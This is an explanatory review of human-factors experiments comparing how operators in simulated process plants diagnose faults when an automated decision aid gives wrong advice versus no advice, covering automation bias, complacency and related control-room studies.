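# Wrong versus missing automated advice in process control: effects on fault diagnosis

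## What does an operator do when an automated diagnosis fails?

In supervisory control, a human operator monitors an automated process and steps in when something fails. Chemical plants, power networks and aircraft all rely on it. While the equipment works, automatic controllers hold pressures, temperatures and flows steady, and the operator mostly watches. When a valve sticks or a sensor fails, the operator has to diagnose the fault, arrange a repair and keep the process within safe limits until the repair takes effect. Designers often add a decision aid, which is software that names the likely fault and sometimes also recommends or carries out the repair.

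A decision aid can fail by naming the wrong fault or by naming none. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, compared the two failures in a process-control simulation and found that a wrong diagnosis lowered accuracy much more than a missing one. The meaning of such a result depends on how hard the fault is to find by hand, what the operators had learned to expect, and whether an alarm still went off when the diagnosis did not appear.

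### From alarm to repair

The operator's difficulty predates today's decision aids. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that automation leaves people to monitor the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong. Taking over requires manual skill to steady the process and reasoning to find the fault, and both fade without use. Bainbridge also noted that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens, so plants need alarms.

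Clegg, Wickens and colleagues, in *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, split the handling of a failure into monitoring, detection, diagnosis and fault management. An alarm does most of the detection. A decision aid that names the fault does much of the diagnosis, and one that lists or performs the remedial steps also does part of the fault management. The degree of automation is how much of the perceiving, diagnosing, deciding and acting the machine does. Unless the machine does everything, the operator is still responsible for verification at each alarm, which means checking the aid's diagnosis against the plant's own readings before acting on it.

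### AutoCAMS, the simulated plant

Most process-control experiments on this question use AutoCAMS, a laboratory simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. It is based on a program that psychologists wrote to study complex performance under stress. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes the current version most fully.

Five subsystems keep the cabin habitable by controlling oxygen, nitrogen (and with it cabin pressure), carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity. Normally, each subsystem keeps its value within a target range without operator intervention. Nine malfunctions can occur, all in the oxygen or nitrogen subsystem. They include a blocked valve, a leaking valve, a valve stuck open, a defective sensor and a defective mixer valve.

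When the system registers a fault, a master alarm turns on and a clock starts counting the seconds. The operator must identify the specific cause and pick the matching repair order from a maintenance menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which the operator controls the affected subsystem manually. If the order was right, the alarm then turns green and automatic control resumes. If it was wrong, the alarm stays red and the operator must keep controlling the subsystem manually until a correct repair is complete.

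The operator checks a diagnosis against tank levels, valve flows and a history graph for each subsystem. Each of these appears only when the operator clicks on it and disappears after 10 seconds, so the log file records exactly which readings the operator opened before sending a repair order. Two readings are enough to confirm the simplest faults, and three or four are enough for faults of medium difficulty. To confirm the hardest faults, the operator must also intervene in the system and watch how it responds.

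Meanwhile, the operator has to record the carbon dioxide level every 60 seconds and click an icon as fast as possible when it appears, roughly twice a minute. The click supposedly confirms the radio link with the spacecraft. These secondary tasks matter to the results because verification takes time, and an operator who skips it has more time for everything else.

The decision aid in AutoCAMS is the Automated Fault Identification and Recovery Agent (AFIRA). Manzey and colleagues built three versions, all of which display the same diagnosis when the alarm turns on. The first leaves the rest to the operator, the second adds a list of suitable actions, and the third, the most automated, also carries out those actions once the operator confirms.

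A simplified example, with symptoms not taken from the simulation's own list, shows how an operator can check a diagnosis. Suppose the alarm turns red, the cabin's oxygen level is falling, and the aid displays "Oxygen valve leak" and advises turning the oxygen flow to high. The history graph slopes downward and the flow meter shows less oxygen arriving than the cabin needs, but both readings fit a blocked valve as well as a leak. The operator can tell the two faults apart by checking the tank level. If the valve leaks, oxygen escapes on its way to the cabin, and the tank empties faster than the metered flow can explain. If the valve is blocked, the oxygen stays in the tank and the level hardly changes.

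An operator who checks the tank level and finds it steady therefore has good reason to reject the aid's diagnosis and order the repair for a blocked valve. But the level means little until the operator compares it with the flow, so someone can open every necessary reading and still miss the contradiction. *Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, makes the same point about the real task, where operators have to compare readings to tell similar faults apart.

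### Four conditions and what their comparison measures

The experiments place operators in up to four situations. With a correct aid, the displayed diagnosis matches the fault. In the "automation wrong" condition, the aid displays an incorrect diagnosis. In the "automation gone" condition, an aid that operators have relied on gives no diagnosis. A no-aid control group diagnoses every fault by hand.

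Studies usually measure accuracy, the time to a correct repair order, and the time a critical value such as oxygen spends outside its target range. Definitions of accuracy vary. Manzey and colleagues counted the share of faults for which the first repair order was correct, whereas Clegg and colleagues divided each person's correct repairs by all the repairs that person ordered. The two groups' percentages are therefore not directly comparable.

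In an invented example, a control group working without an aid diagnoses 80 percent of faults correctly. Operators who have been using an aid diagnose 95 percent correctly when its advice is correct, 70 percent when the aid is gone, and 30 percent when its advice is wrong. Compared with the control group, correct advice raises accuracy by 15 points and wrong advice lowers it by 50. Operators who lose the aid do 10 points worse than the control group because they have come to depend on it. Their accuracy is 40 points lower with a wrong diagnosis than with none. Comparing wrong advice only with correct advice would give a difference of 65 points, which overstates the harm because it includes the loss of a 15-point benefit that the control group never had.

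The control group also helps check whether a fault was simply hard to diagnose, which may be why many people got it wrong when the aid misdiagnosed it. Manzey and colleagues could rule this out because 13 of the 14 people in their manual group sent the correct repair order for the same fault that the aid misdiagnosed for everyone else.

The gap between the automation-gone condition and the control group is harder to interpret. By the time the aid disappears, the control group has spent the whole session diagnosing faults, while the aided group has spent much of it checking or accepting the aid's answers. If the aided group then performs worse, the cause may be surprise, having watched the plant less closely, or lack of recent practice, and accuracy alone cannot distinguish these causes. Initial training also matters, because operators better trained in manual diagnosis should cope better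 when the aid is gone. Manzey's engineering students spent a four-and-a-half-hour session learning the system and its faults, while Clegg and colleagues set aside about an hour for AutoCAMS.

### Three kinds of absence

Operators can be left without a diagnosis in very different situations. If the aid's withdrawal is announced, they know before the next fault that they will have to work without it. The last part of Manzey and colleagues' experiment came close to this. Participants worked through five 40-minute blocks. The aided groups had AFIRA in the second, third and fourth, and everyone returned to manual work in the fifth. A planned return of this kind tests whether operators have kept their skills after a period of automation. It puts little strain on vigilance because they aren't expecting a diagnosis from the system.

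The aid can also fail to give a diagnosis even when the alarm works. Clegg and colleagues created this situation in the final block of their session. The master alarm turned from green to red as usual, but the aid was unexpectedly unavailable, and participants had to diagnose, repair and control the system on their own. This report calls the situation "automation gone". The operator knows that something is wrong and can see that the aid has given no diagnosis.

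A silent miss removes the alarm as well as the diagnosis. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey gave participants 14 faults, and AFIRA produced neither an alarm nor a diagnosis for the tenth and thirteenth. Only participants who kept opening readings while the plant seemed normal had a chance to notice. Bainbridge had already described how automatic control can compensate for a developing fault and so hide the trend until it is beyond control, and therefore argued that "automatic systems should fail obviously". An aid that gives no diagnosis while a red alarm is showing fails obviously, unlike a silent miss, so findings about one do not carry over to the other.

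### Errors, habits and the first failure

A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, and an omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not report it. Bahner and colleagues counted a commission error when a participant sent the wrong repair order that AFIRA had suggested, and an omission error when a participant had not responded to an unannounced fault by the time a value crossed the outer boundary of its target range. An operator who misdiagnoses a fault when the alarm works but the aid gives no diagnosis has, strictly speaking, made neither error, because there was no advice to follow and the alarm reported the fault. Comparisons of wrong and missing advice therefore use accuracy and time instead of counts of the two errors.

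Automation bias and complacency are two further habits that can lead to such errors. Automation bias, an idea the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced in the 1990s, is the tendency to use automated advice as a shortcut instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. Complacency is monitoring or checking too little when automation has been reliable. In AutoCAMS, the click log shows complacency when an operator opens few readings while all seems well, or sends a repair order before opening the readings needed to verify the diagnosis.

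Wickens and colleagues link automation wrong with automation bias and automation gone with complacency, but Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), treats bias and complacency as overlapping, with attention central to both. The review finds that complacency arises when other tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. An operator can follow a wrong diagnosis after skipping checks or after looking directly at readings that contradict it.

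The last basic term, first failure, means the first time the aid fails after a run of correct advice. Participants usually know that this could happen. Both Manzey's and Clegg's groups told them beforehand that the aid was fallible and that they should verify its diagnoses. But experiencing a failure changes their behaviour a good deal. Reichenbach and colleagues gave 88 engineering students a wrong diagnosis at the end of a session. For half of them it was the aid's first failure, and 9 of those 44 (20.4 percent) followed the bad advice. The other 44 had already received one wrong diagnosis at the start, and only 2 of them (4.5 percent) followed the one at the end. The difference in errors was statistically significant, though the numbers are small. Those who had seen the earlier failure also checked more thoroughly in between, opening 97.4 percent of the readings needed for verification,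 against 92.0 percent in a comparable group that had seen no failure. Averaging first and later failures would combine two different states of mind, and where aids rarely fail, the first failure may be the only one an operator experiences.

It also means the experiments need more participants, because each person can experience a first failure only once. Clegg and colleagues compared wrong and missing diagnoses by showing both to the same people, always with the wrong one first. Those participants had reason to be wary by the second failure, so the missing diagnosis could have seemed less harmful than if it had come as a complete surprise. Wickens and colleagues criticised earlier research for confounding the type of error with how much people expected it in this way. They used separate groups, so that the first failure was a wrong diagnosis for some participants and a missing one for others.

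## What happened when the aid was wrong and when it was gone?

Wrong and missing advice are hard to compare fairly because the harm a failure does depends partly on whether the operator expected it. Suppose an experimenter gives operators an aid that misdiagnoses one fault in five, then switches it off without warning on the last trial. By then the operators have learned to check its diagnoses but not to work without it. They may therefore cope better with wrong advice than with none, which would make missing advice look more harmful. The ranking could reverse if the aid often gave no diagnosis and gave a wrong one only once. Wickens and colleagues avoided this problem by making both failures equally unexpected.

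Research on alarm systems had already given some reason to suspect that wrong advice would be worse than missing advice, because false alarms had caused more trouble than missed ones. A false alarm resembles a wrong diagnosis, since both give the operator false information, and a missed alarm resembles a missing diagnosis. But the harm probably has different causes. People who hear too many false alarms start to ignore the alarm or turn it off. Wickens calls this the "cry wolf" effect in *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*. A wrong diagnosis from an aid that has always been right does harm because the operator believes it. The alarm research therefore couldn't settle whether wrong advice is also worse with decision aids.

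### One unexpected failure per person

The experiment had a control group and two other groups. Those two first completed several trials in which the aid was always correct, so that they came to depend on it. The aid then failed unexpectedly, giving one group incorrect advice and the other none. Before the failure, neither group had more reason from experience than the other to distrust the aid.

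Instructions can also create expectations. In their later study of time of day, Clegg and colleagues warned participants that the aid was fallible. Such a warning prepares people better for a wrong diagnosis than for a missing one. If participants in the 2015 experiment heard a similar warning, it should have made wrong advice less harmful, so it can't explain why wrong advice was worse than no advice.

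Correct advice made diagnosis faster and more accurate and reduced workload. When the aid failed, all three got worse. Accuracy fell much further with wrong advice than with missing advice. Participants whose aid was gone lost some accuracy and took longer, which Wickens and colleagues interpreted as a sign of complacency. In their abstract, they report the direction of these effects without percentages. They claim a larger effect of wrong advice only for accuracy, so the abstract is not evidence that the two failures differed in workload.

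The times also need careful interpretation. An operator who believes a wrong diagnosis can send a repair order within seconds, but the speed is no advantage when the order is for the wrong fault. An operator with no diagnosis has to open the readings and work out the fault, which accounts for some of the extra time. Only a delay beyond the control group's time would suggest that reliance on the aid had left people less prepared.

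Each participant in the aided groups contributed only one critical trial, so the result rests on very few events. It can't show whether the people who followed the wrong advice would have done so again a week later. The size of the effect must also depend on how believable the wrong diagnosis was. Sebok, Wickens and Sargent later summarized the experiment in *Development, Testing, and Validation of a Model-Based Tool to Predict Operator Responses*, and described the guidance that participants tended to follow as "incorrect yet plausible". An aid that attributed an oxygen fault to the nitrogen supply would presumably have misled fewer people. The experiment also took place in a laboratory simulation, where a wrong repair endangers nobody.

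Based on the comparison, Wickens and colleagues recommended that designers make decision aids indicate lower confidence in uncertain environments. Wickens later gave the example of an aid that displays 70 percent confidence in its recommendation. The recommendation to designers is reasonable, but the comparison did not test it. The groups differed in whether the aid was correct, wrong, gone or never there, not in whether it displayed its confidence. For the recommendation to work, the aid's confidence has to be lower when it is wrong, and operators have to check more carefully when they see low confidence.

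### The size of the difference

The time-of-day study shows roughly how large the difference can be. Clegg and colleagues used a method like that of the 2015 experiment, except that every participant experienced both failures. Forty-nine people took part in the AutoCAMS sessions. They trained around midday and came back two or three days later, some at 5 a.m. and others at 5 p.m. The first two blocks contained routine faults with correct advice. In the third block the aid gave a wrong diagnosis and wrong steps for managing the fault, and in the fourth it was unavailable. The table shows the averages.

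| Clegg and colleagues | Aid correct | Automation wrong | Automation gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct repairs as a share of all repairs ordered | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.66 |
| Seconds the affected system spent out of range | 84.9 | 177.4 | 130.2 |

Accuracy was 72 points lower with wrong advice than with correct advice, and 23 points lower with no advice. The standard errors were only 0.04 to 0.05, so the difference between wrong and missing advice is very unlikely to be due to chance. Someone who followed the wrong advice once and then ordered the right repair would score 0.5. The average score with wrong advice was 0.17, so many participants must have ordered several wrong repairs or never found the right one.

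People took their first diagnostic action about 6.7 seconds after the alarm turned red, with no significant difference between the conditions, so the problem was not that they overlooked the fault. Clegg and colleagues also counted how many of the five steps needed to be certain of the diagnosis each person took before ordering a repair. People took the most steps when the aid was gone. The 5 p.m. group checked no more when the aid's diagnosis was wrong than when it was correct. The 5 a.m. group did check more when it was wrong, perhaps because they were working to stay alert, but their accuracy was not significantly better.

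The fixed order of the two failures may account for some of the 49-point gap between them. The fault with the wrong diagnosis also came later in its block, after 10 of 15 minutes, when attention may have drifted, whereas the fault with no diagnosis came one minute into a five-minute block. This left five minutes to deal with the first fault and four to deal with the second. If the measurement stopped at the end of the block, the system was out of range for about 59 percent of the remaining time with wrong advice and 54 percent with none. This difference is small, so the out-of-range times are much weaker evidence than the accuracy scores.

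This study also had no control group, so it can't show how far 0.66 is below what people would have achieved if they had never had the aid. The 2015 experiment avoids the order problem and supports the direction of the difference. The later figures indicate its rough size but probably overstate it.

### Asking people to pay attention

If operators accept wrong advice or lose track of the plant because they have stopped paying attention to it, the simplest remedy would be to tell them to pay attention. Clegg, Vieane and colleagues tried this in *The effects of automation-induced complacency on fault diagnosis and management performance* (2014), before the 2015 experiment. They varied the instructions so that some participants would feel more engaged and accountable than others. After several routine faults, the aid failed at the same time as a fault occurred, and a second failure followed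 shortly afterwards.

The first failure significantly impaired both diagnosis and fault management, and there were comparatively few differences between the more and less attentive groups. This is a reason not to rely on instructions alone, though it doesn't prove that attention is unimportant. A few sentences at the start of a session may not change how closely people watch a plant an hour later. Experiencing a failure seems to work better, since students in Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment who had already received one wrong diagnosis rarely followed the next. The 2014 study compared instructions, so it doesn't help determine whether wrong advice is worse than missing advice.

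### Losing the aid during another task

These experiments were part of a NASA-funded project on long space missions. Gore's *Using Empirical Research and Human Performance Modeling to Predict Astronaut Performance* describes the project's worst-case scenario, in which tired astronauts with too little to do suddenly face an automation failure that they must diagnose at once. In such an emergency, an astronaut may already be busy with another task, and diagnosing the fault takes time away from it.

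Wickens, Vieanne and colleagues measured this effect in *Visual attention allocation between robotic arm and environmental process control*. Just over 50 engineering students and psychology graduate students ran AutoCAMS while operating a simulated robotic arm with an astronaut attached to its end. One group steered the arm by hand along a set path. The other group had an autopilot to steer it, but still had to slow the arm at corners, watch for hazards and choose camera views. Everyone had to stop the arm whenever the life-support system needed more than a glance. A head tracker recorded which task they were facing.

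The aid gave correct advice for six trials. On the seventh, its box still signalled a fault but contained no diagnosis or guidance. Nobody had told the participants that this could happen. In the autopilot group, the share of time spent looking at AutoCAMS while managing the fault rose from 73 percent on the sixth trial to 83 percent on the seventh, a statistically significant increase. An operator who loses the aid may therefore still find the fault but have less attention for other work, which diagnostic accuracy doesn't measure. Nobody in this experiment received wrong advice, so it doesn't show whether a wrong diagnosis would take more or less attention away from the arm.

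Participants did not rate the difficulty of the seventh trial separately, so Wickens and colleagues estimated it from the workload data of the 2015 experiment. They estimated that managing a fault was about 50 percent more difficult with the aid gone than with it working. They gave no matching estimate for a wrong diagnosis, so the figure can't show whether a wrong aid or a missing one is more demanding.

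They used the difficulty ratings to test a model of how people divide their time between tasks when they can't do both at once. The model originally predicted that a task would attract attention if it had high priority, was interesting and conspicuous, and was easy:

Attractiveness = priority + interest + salience − difficulty

After looking at the data, the researchers removed priority and reversed the sign of difficulty, because participants had spent longer on the harder tasks. The revised model accounted for 96 percent of the variation in attention across eight conditions. However, that fit is to only eight averages, which the researchers had also used to guide the revision, and two of them relied on the borrowed estimate of difficulty. The revision has some independent support. *Time Sharing Between Robotics and Process Control* (Wickens, Gutzwiller and colleagues, 2016) reports the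 robotic-arm study alongside a first experiment with different tasks, in which priority also had no influence.

### From the experiment to a prediction tool

The project's main product was the Space Performance Research Integration Tool (S-PRINT), software that simulates an astronaut at work and predicts how performance will change when automation fails. Sebok and colleagues based its treatment of automation on three properties. The first two are the degree of automation and its reliability. Performance after a failure gets worse as the degree of automation rises, and also as reliability rises, because people then expect failures less. The third property is whether anything alerts the operator to the failure. The model adds a penalty if a broken sensor's display keeps showing bad data, but not if the display goes blank.

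This third penalty comes partly from the 2015 finding that people followed incorrect guidance. By the same logic, a wrong diagnosis would incur the penalty because it looks just like a correct one, but an empty diagnosis box beside a red alarm would not. S-PRINT adds the three scores with equal weight and uses the total to lengthen simulated task times. Longer times represent the experiment's results poorly, because the greatest harm from wrong advice was to accuracy. For example, a longer time doesn't describe the error well when an operator quickly orders the wrong repair.

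The team used the robotic-arm experiment to check the tool's predictions. Predicted and observed times correlated at 0.99 for detecting the fault and 0.88 for repairing it. Each correlation is based on only four averages, one for each combination of aid (present or gone) and arm task (easier or harder). With four points, a correlation of at least 0.88 in either direction would arise by chance about 12 percent of the time, and one of at least 0.99 about 1 percent of the time. A high correlation also doesn't guarantee accurate times, because doubling every prediction would leave the correlation unchanged. The check covered the tool's predictions for the loss of the aid, but not for wrong advice.

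## Do other process-control experiments find the same difference?

The evidence for a large difference between the effects of wrong and missing advice comes so far from one team's work on one NASA project. Manzey and colleagues ran a related AutoCAMS experiment in Berlin and published it three years before Wickens and colleagues published theirs. It included a wrong diagnosis, a period without the aid and a manual control group, but it was designed to test whether aids that take over more of the work bring both larger benefits and larger drawbacks.

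### What correct advice was worth

The researchers randomly assigned 56 engineering students to four groups of 14. Three groups each used one of the three versions of AFIRA, and the fourth worked by hand throughout. Each of the five blocks contained six routine faults, matched across blocks for type and difficulty so that easier faults could not explain an improvement. Everyone worked by hand in Block 1, which gave each group a baseline.

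Accuracy in Block 1 was between 81 and 87 percent. In Blocks 2 to 4 it rose to about 100 percent in the three aided groups, while the manual group averaged 91 percent. Correct advice therefore raised accuracy by only about 9 points, because the well-trained students had little room to improve. Wrong advice could in principle have lowered it by as much as 91 points.

The aids helped more with speed. Participants with the most automated aid sent the correct repair order 20.9 seconds after the alarm on average, compared with 28.3 seconds for those shown only a diagnosis and 28.5 for those also shown a list of actions. All three aids displayed the same diagnosis at the same moment, and Manzey and colleagues concluded that people with the most automated aid accepted it sooner.

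The most automated aid also kept the process steadier, as expected, since it was the only version that did some of the controlling. Oxygen was outside its target range for about 103 seconds with this aid, compared with 143 seconds in the diagnosis-only group. Participants with the most automated aid got better at recording carbon dioxide on time as soon as they had it. The other aided groups improved more slowly, and the manual group hardly improved. Workload ratings fell in every group over these blocks, with the largest drop in the group with the most automated aid.

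### One wrong diagnosis

By the end of Block 4, AFIRA had correctly diagnosed 18 experimental faults in a row. It then gave a wrong diagnosis for an extra, seventh fault, and 18 of the 42 participants who saw it ordered the repair it suggested. The share was 42.9 percent in the group with the diagnosis alone, 50 percent in the group with the list of actions and 35.7 percent in the group with the most automated aid. These differences were not significant, and in groups of 14 one person accounts for about seven percentage points. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that a more automated aid misleads more people, but it was too small to rule out a moderate difference.

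In the manual group, who had never had the aid, 13 of 14 people (93 percent) got the same fault right at the first attempt. With wrong advice from AFIRA, at most 57 percent did, a gap of at least 36 points. The 57 percent is an upper limit because it counts all 24 people who did not follow the aid, some of whom may have rejected its diagnosis and then ordered a different wrong repair. Even if all 24 found the fault, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 2 percent of the time.

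Participants made these errors despite the warning to verify each diagnosis. Many did check, and 11 of the 18 who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it. Without the warning, more of them might well have followed the wrong diagnosis.

The share of participants who followed a wrong diagnosis also varies between experiments. It was 21 percent and 75 percent in two earlier AutoCAMS studies that Manzey and colleagues cite from their own laboratory, so 43 percent is not a general rate at which operators follow bad advice. The comparison with the manual group is more useful, because both groups had the same training and faced the same fault.

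### Forty minutes without the aid

In Block 5 the aided groups went back to working by hand. The share of faults they diagnosed correctly did not differ significantly from Block 1, and they found the faults faster, probably because of practice. Manzey and colleagues judged that the aided groups' diagnostic skill had benefited from practice about as much as the manual group's. Checking AFIRA's answers for two hours had apparently maintained the students' knowledge of the plant. People who had accepted the answers without checking them might have done worse, but these students had opened most of the necessary readings throughout.

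Losing the aid did raise workload ratings in all three aided groups, most of all in the group that had used the most automated aid. That group also had more trouble controlling the process. Between Block 1 and Block 5, the other two aided groups became considerably better at keeping oxygen within its range, while this group became slightly worse. AFIRA had made this group's control adjustments for three blocks, so its members had missed the practice the others got.

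This last result is weaker than the one for wrong advice. It reached statistical significance when the researchers combined the two less automated groups and compared them with the third, and they describe the evidence as weak. They also point out that a laboratory session covers in a few hours what takes months or years in a real plant. Operators who have relied on an aid for a year could lose more skill than students who have used it for an afternoon.

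### Why the two failures are not a matched pair

The Berlin results, like those of Wickens and colleagues, show lower accuracy with wrong advice than with missing advice. Accuracy was 57 percent or less when the advice was wrong, but stayed close to its earlier level when the aid was withdrawn. The size of that difference means little, however, because participants encountered the two failures in very different ways.

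The way the aid was withdrawn makes its absence look less harmful than a sudden loss would be. The wrong diagnosis came as a surprise during normal work with the aid, whereas the withdrawal was planned and lasted a whole block. Any confusion would probably have been greatest at the first fault, and averaging over six faults would partly hide it. The withdrawal also came last, when everyone had had more practice and had already seen the aid fail once. People who had followed the wrong diagnosis had seen the alarm stay red after their repair, which gave them a reason to trust their own reading of the plant.

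The warning works in the other direction, since it probably also made wrong advice look less harmful. These data can't show how far the two distortions cancel out.

The comparison with the manual group does not have this problem. It shows that people given a wrong diagnosis did much worse than people who had never had an aid. The 2015 experiment remains the better evidence on the narrower question of whether a wrong diagnosis is worse than unexpectedly getting none.

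The Berlin students trained much longer than Clegg's participants and had to pass a test on the system's faults before the experiment. This may also explain why losing the aid hurt their performance so little.

### Losing more than a diagnosis

In *Automated fault-management in a simulated spaceflight micro-world*, Lorenz, Di Nocera and colleagues (2002) had already studied the complete loss of an aid in essentially the same task. The simplest aid was a computerized guide to finding faults. The medium-level aid diagnosed the fault and recommended how to recover from it, and the high-level aid also carried out the recovery unless the operator vetoed it. The aid failed completely in 10 percent of trials.

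When the automation worked, it made diagnosis faster and more accurate and reduced workload. When it failed, people took longer to identify the fault, and the delay was longer with the medium-level aid than with the high-level one. This surprised the researchers, since one would expect people to lose track of a plant's state as the automation does more. Lorenz and colleagues concluded from the readings participants had opened that the high-level aid freed people from carrying out the recovery, and that they used the time to study the fault.

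In Berlin, the most automated aid seemed to have the opposite effect, since people accepted its diagnoses sooner. A difference in design may explain this. Manzey and colleagues point out that the high-level aid in the 2002 study always waited for a fixed period in case the operator wanted to veto its plan. Confirming quickly saved no time, so participants could use the wait to check the plant. The Berlin aid started work as soon as the participant confirmed, which gave participants a reason to confirm quickly. Manzey and colleagues also noted strong practice effects in the older study, so this explanation is plausible but not certain.

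The 2002 experiment tested missing support and provides little evidence about wrong advice. Its failures also differ from a first failure, because participants lost the aid in one trial out of ten and would soon have learned that this could happen. Losing the aid still slowed them down, and the delay depended on what they had been doing while the aid worked.

Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015) at the Idaho National Laboratory studied automation that controlled the process but did not diagnose faults (*Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*). Participants ran an imaginary chemical plant that mixed a product with hot water for two customers. They had to keep seven values within range, including tank levels, a water temperature and the concentration of each customer's mixture.

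The participants were 16 employees of the laboratory, four of whom had worked as process operators. An earlier version of the experiment with 101 psychology students had produced messy data because many lost control of the plant and never regained it. This time everyone trained for a day and had to run the plant for ten minutes without a safety shutdown before they could continue. They returned for four sessions, each with a 20-minute run at every level of automation.

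At the manual level, participants set the valves, pumps and heater themselves. At the intermediate level, the software suggested a correction when a value was about to leave its range, and participants could accept or ignore it. At the adaptable level, participants chose which sections of the plant to automate, and at the automatic level, the automation ran everything unless they stepped in. Each run included two pump faults, in which either the automatic control failed and the participant had to override it, or a pump slowly lost flow with no explicit indication. A fault could start only when all seven values were within range, so participants who had been controlling the plant badly did not begin at a disadvantage.

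More automation kept the plant in range for longer during normal operation, but for less time after a fault. In the first minute after a change in a customer's order, at least one value was out of range for 8.0 seconds under manual control and 1.0 second under automatic control. In the minute after a fault, the plant was out of range for 5.8 seconds at the manual level, 7.0 at the intermediate, 11.9 at the adaptable and 16.7 at the automatic level.

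Safety shutdowns followed a similar pattern, averaging 0.06 per fault under manual control and 0.13 under automatic control. That comparison is weak because one participant had 23 shutdowns, close to half of the total. Le Blanc and colleagues also report these results as averages without significance tests. The times out of range are more convincing because they rise at each step from manual to automatic.

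Each participant faced 32 pump faults, so the faults were hardly unexpected, and time out of range fell from 15.1 seconds on the first day to 8.1 on the fourth. Participants still coped worst when the automation had been running the whole plant. Losing automation can therefore impair performance even when operators know that it will happen sooner or later. Block 5 was easier for the Berlin students because a red alarm announced each fault and they were already controlling the plant by hand.

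The Idaho averages fit a broader pattern from a meta-analysis led by Linda Onnasch, one of Manzey's co-authors, which *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* summarizes. As the degree of automation rises, routine performance improves and workload falls, but people know less about the current state of the system and perform worse when they have to take over. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The Berlin results for oxygen control also fit this pattern, but the identification times of Lorenz and colleagues do not. This does not make a missing diagnosis worse than a wrong one, but it does mean that "missing" can range from an empty text box to a plant that nobody is controlling.

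### Control rooms with AI support

More recent control-room experiments use AI that predicts faults and proposes responses, and they mainly compare people with and without this support. In *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), 92 participants, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant. There were four groups of 23. The first had the basic system, the second had one that filtered out less important alarms, the third also had procedures on screen, and the fourth had all of this plus AI decision support. Comparing the third and fourth groups therefore isolates the effect of the AI.

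The three scenarios were a failed pressure controller, a failed nitrogen supply and a cooling problem that set off a flood of alarms. They are more realistic than the faults in AutoCAMS, and most of the participants knew something about chemical plants. But the groups differed in which support they had, not in whether the AI's advice was right, so the comparison can't separate the harm of wrong advice from the harm of missing advice.

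*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes a similar comparison of two groups in a formaldehyde simulator. Both groups had procedures on screen, and one also had a box where the AI named the root cause of a predicted failure, even before the alarm. If the box stays empty, the operator can't easily tell whether the AI has failed or has nothing to report, whereas in AutoCAMS the red alarm makes the missing diagnosis obvious.

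*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (2024) found that this kind of support could improve performance and reduce workload, but that operators might understand the situation less well as they came to rely on its guidance. Wickens and colleagues deliberately created similar reliance before making their aid fail. To repeat their test with a modern system, researchers would have to have the AI give correct advice for a while, then give some operators a plausible but wrong cause and others no cause.

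Experiments that include wrong AI advice are easier to find outside process control. In a study of emergency medical decisions, *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), each participant saw some cases without AI and others with recommendations, nine correct and three wrong. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports an experiment in which Siemens factory workers inspected products with AI help. They overruled 86.4 percent of the AI's wrong predictions, and 96.9 percent when heatmaps showed which parts of the product image had influenced the prediction. The workers did much better than the Berlin students, but an inspector can look directly at the product, while an AutoCAMS operator has to infer a hidden fault from several readings.

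*OperAItor* (2026) used language models instead of human operators to choose supervisory actions for a simulated reactor and distillation plant in 20 fault scenarios. The plant stopped 18 times when no model acted. It stopped between 5 and 8 times with each of three models when software checked their proposed actions. With a fourth model, Llama 3.2 3B, checking whether each action was admissible cut the stops from 13 to 7.

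The 18 stops in the baseline without a model are a poor guide to how an operator would do without advice, so the lower count of 13 with poor advice is weak evidence that poor advice is better than none. In that baseline, no operator diagnosed the fault by hand, and the plant was left to its automatic controllers and protective functions. In AutoCAMS, a missing diagnosis leaves a trained person in charge, and that person often finds the fault.

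*ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for checking industrial advice from language models against a plant's rules, leaves automation bias to studies with real operators. *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) notes little discussion of how to present AI diagnoses to nuclear operators. For now, the older simulations remain the main evidence on what people do when the diagnosis is wrong or missing. The table compares the three discussed here. A dash marks a condition that a comparison does not include.

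| Experiment and measure | Aid or automation working | Wrong advice | Aid or automation lost | Manual work for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manzey and colleagues: faults diagnosed correctly | About 100% | At most 57% | No significant change from 81–86% in Block 1 | 91% on routine faults, 93% on the misdiagnosed fault |
| Lorenz and colleagues: time to identify the fault | Shorter | – | Longer, more so with the medium-level than the high-level aid | – |
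| Le Blanc and colleagues: seconds out of range in one minute | 1.0 after a changed order, fully automatic | – | 16.7 after a fault, fully automatic | 8.0 after a changed order, 5.8 after a fault |

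## Why does a wrong diagnosis do more harm than none?

When an alarm goes off and the aid shows no diagnosis, the operator can see that it is missing and has to start looking for the fault. If the aid shows a wrong diagnosis, the operator can order a repair straight away, because the diagnosis looks the same as the correct ones that came before it. The operator will discover the error only by suspecting the aid or checking its diagnoses out of habit.

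A diagnosis also changes the operator's task. Without one, the operator of AutoCAMS must choose among nine malfunctions, and a guess would usually be wrong, so the operator gains little by skipping the readings. When the aid gives a diagnosis, the operator only has to accept or reject it, and accepting has always worked so far. A plausible wrong diagnosis also fits some of the readings, so an operator who looks for signs that the aid is right will find some. In the earlier example of the blocked oxygen valve, only the tank level contradicted the aid's diagnosis of a leak.

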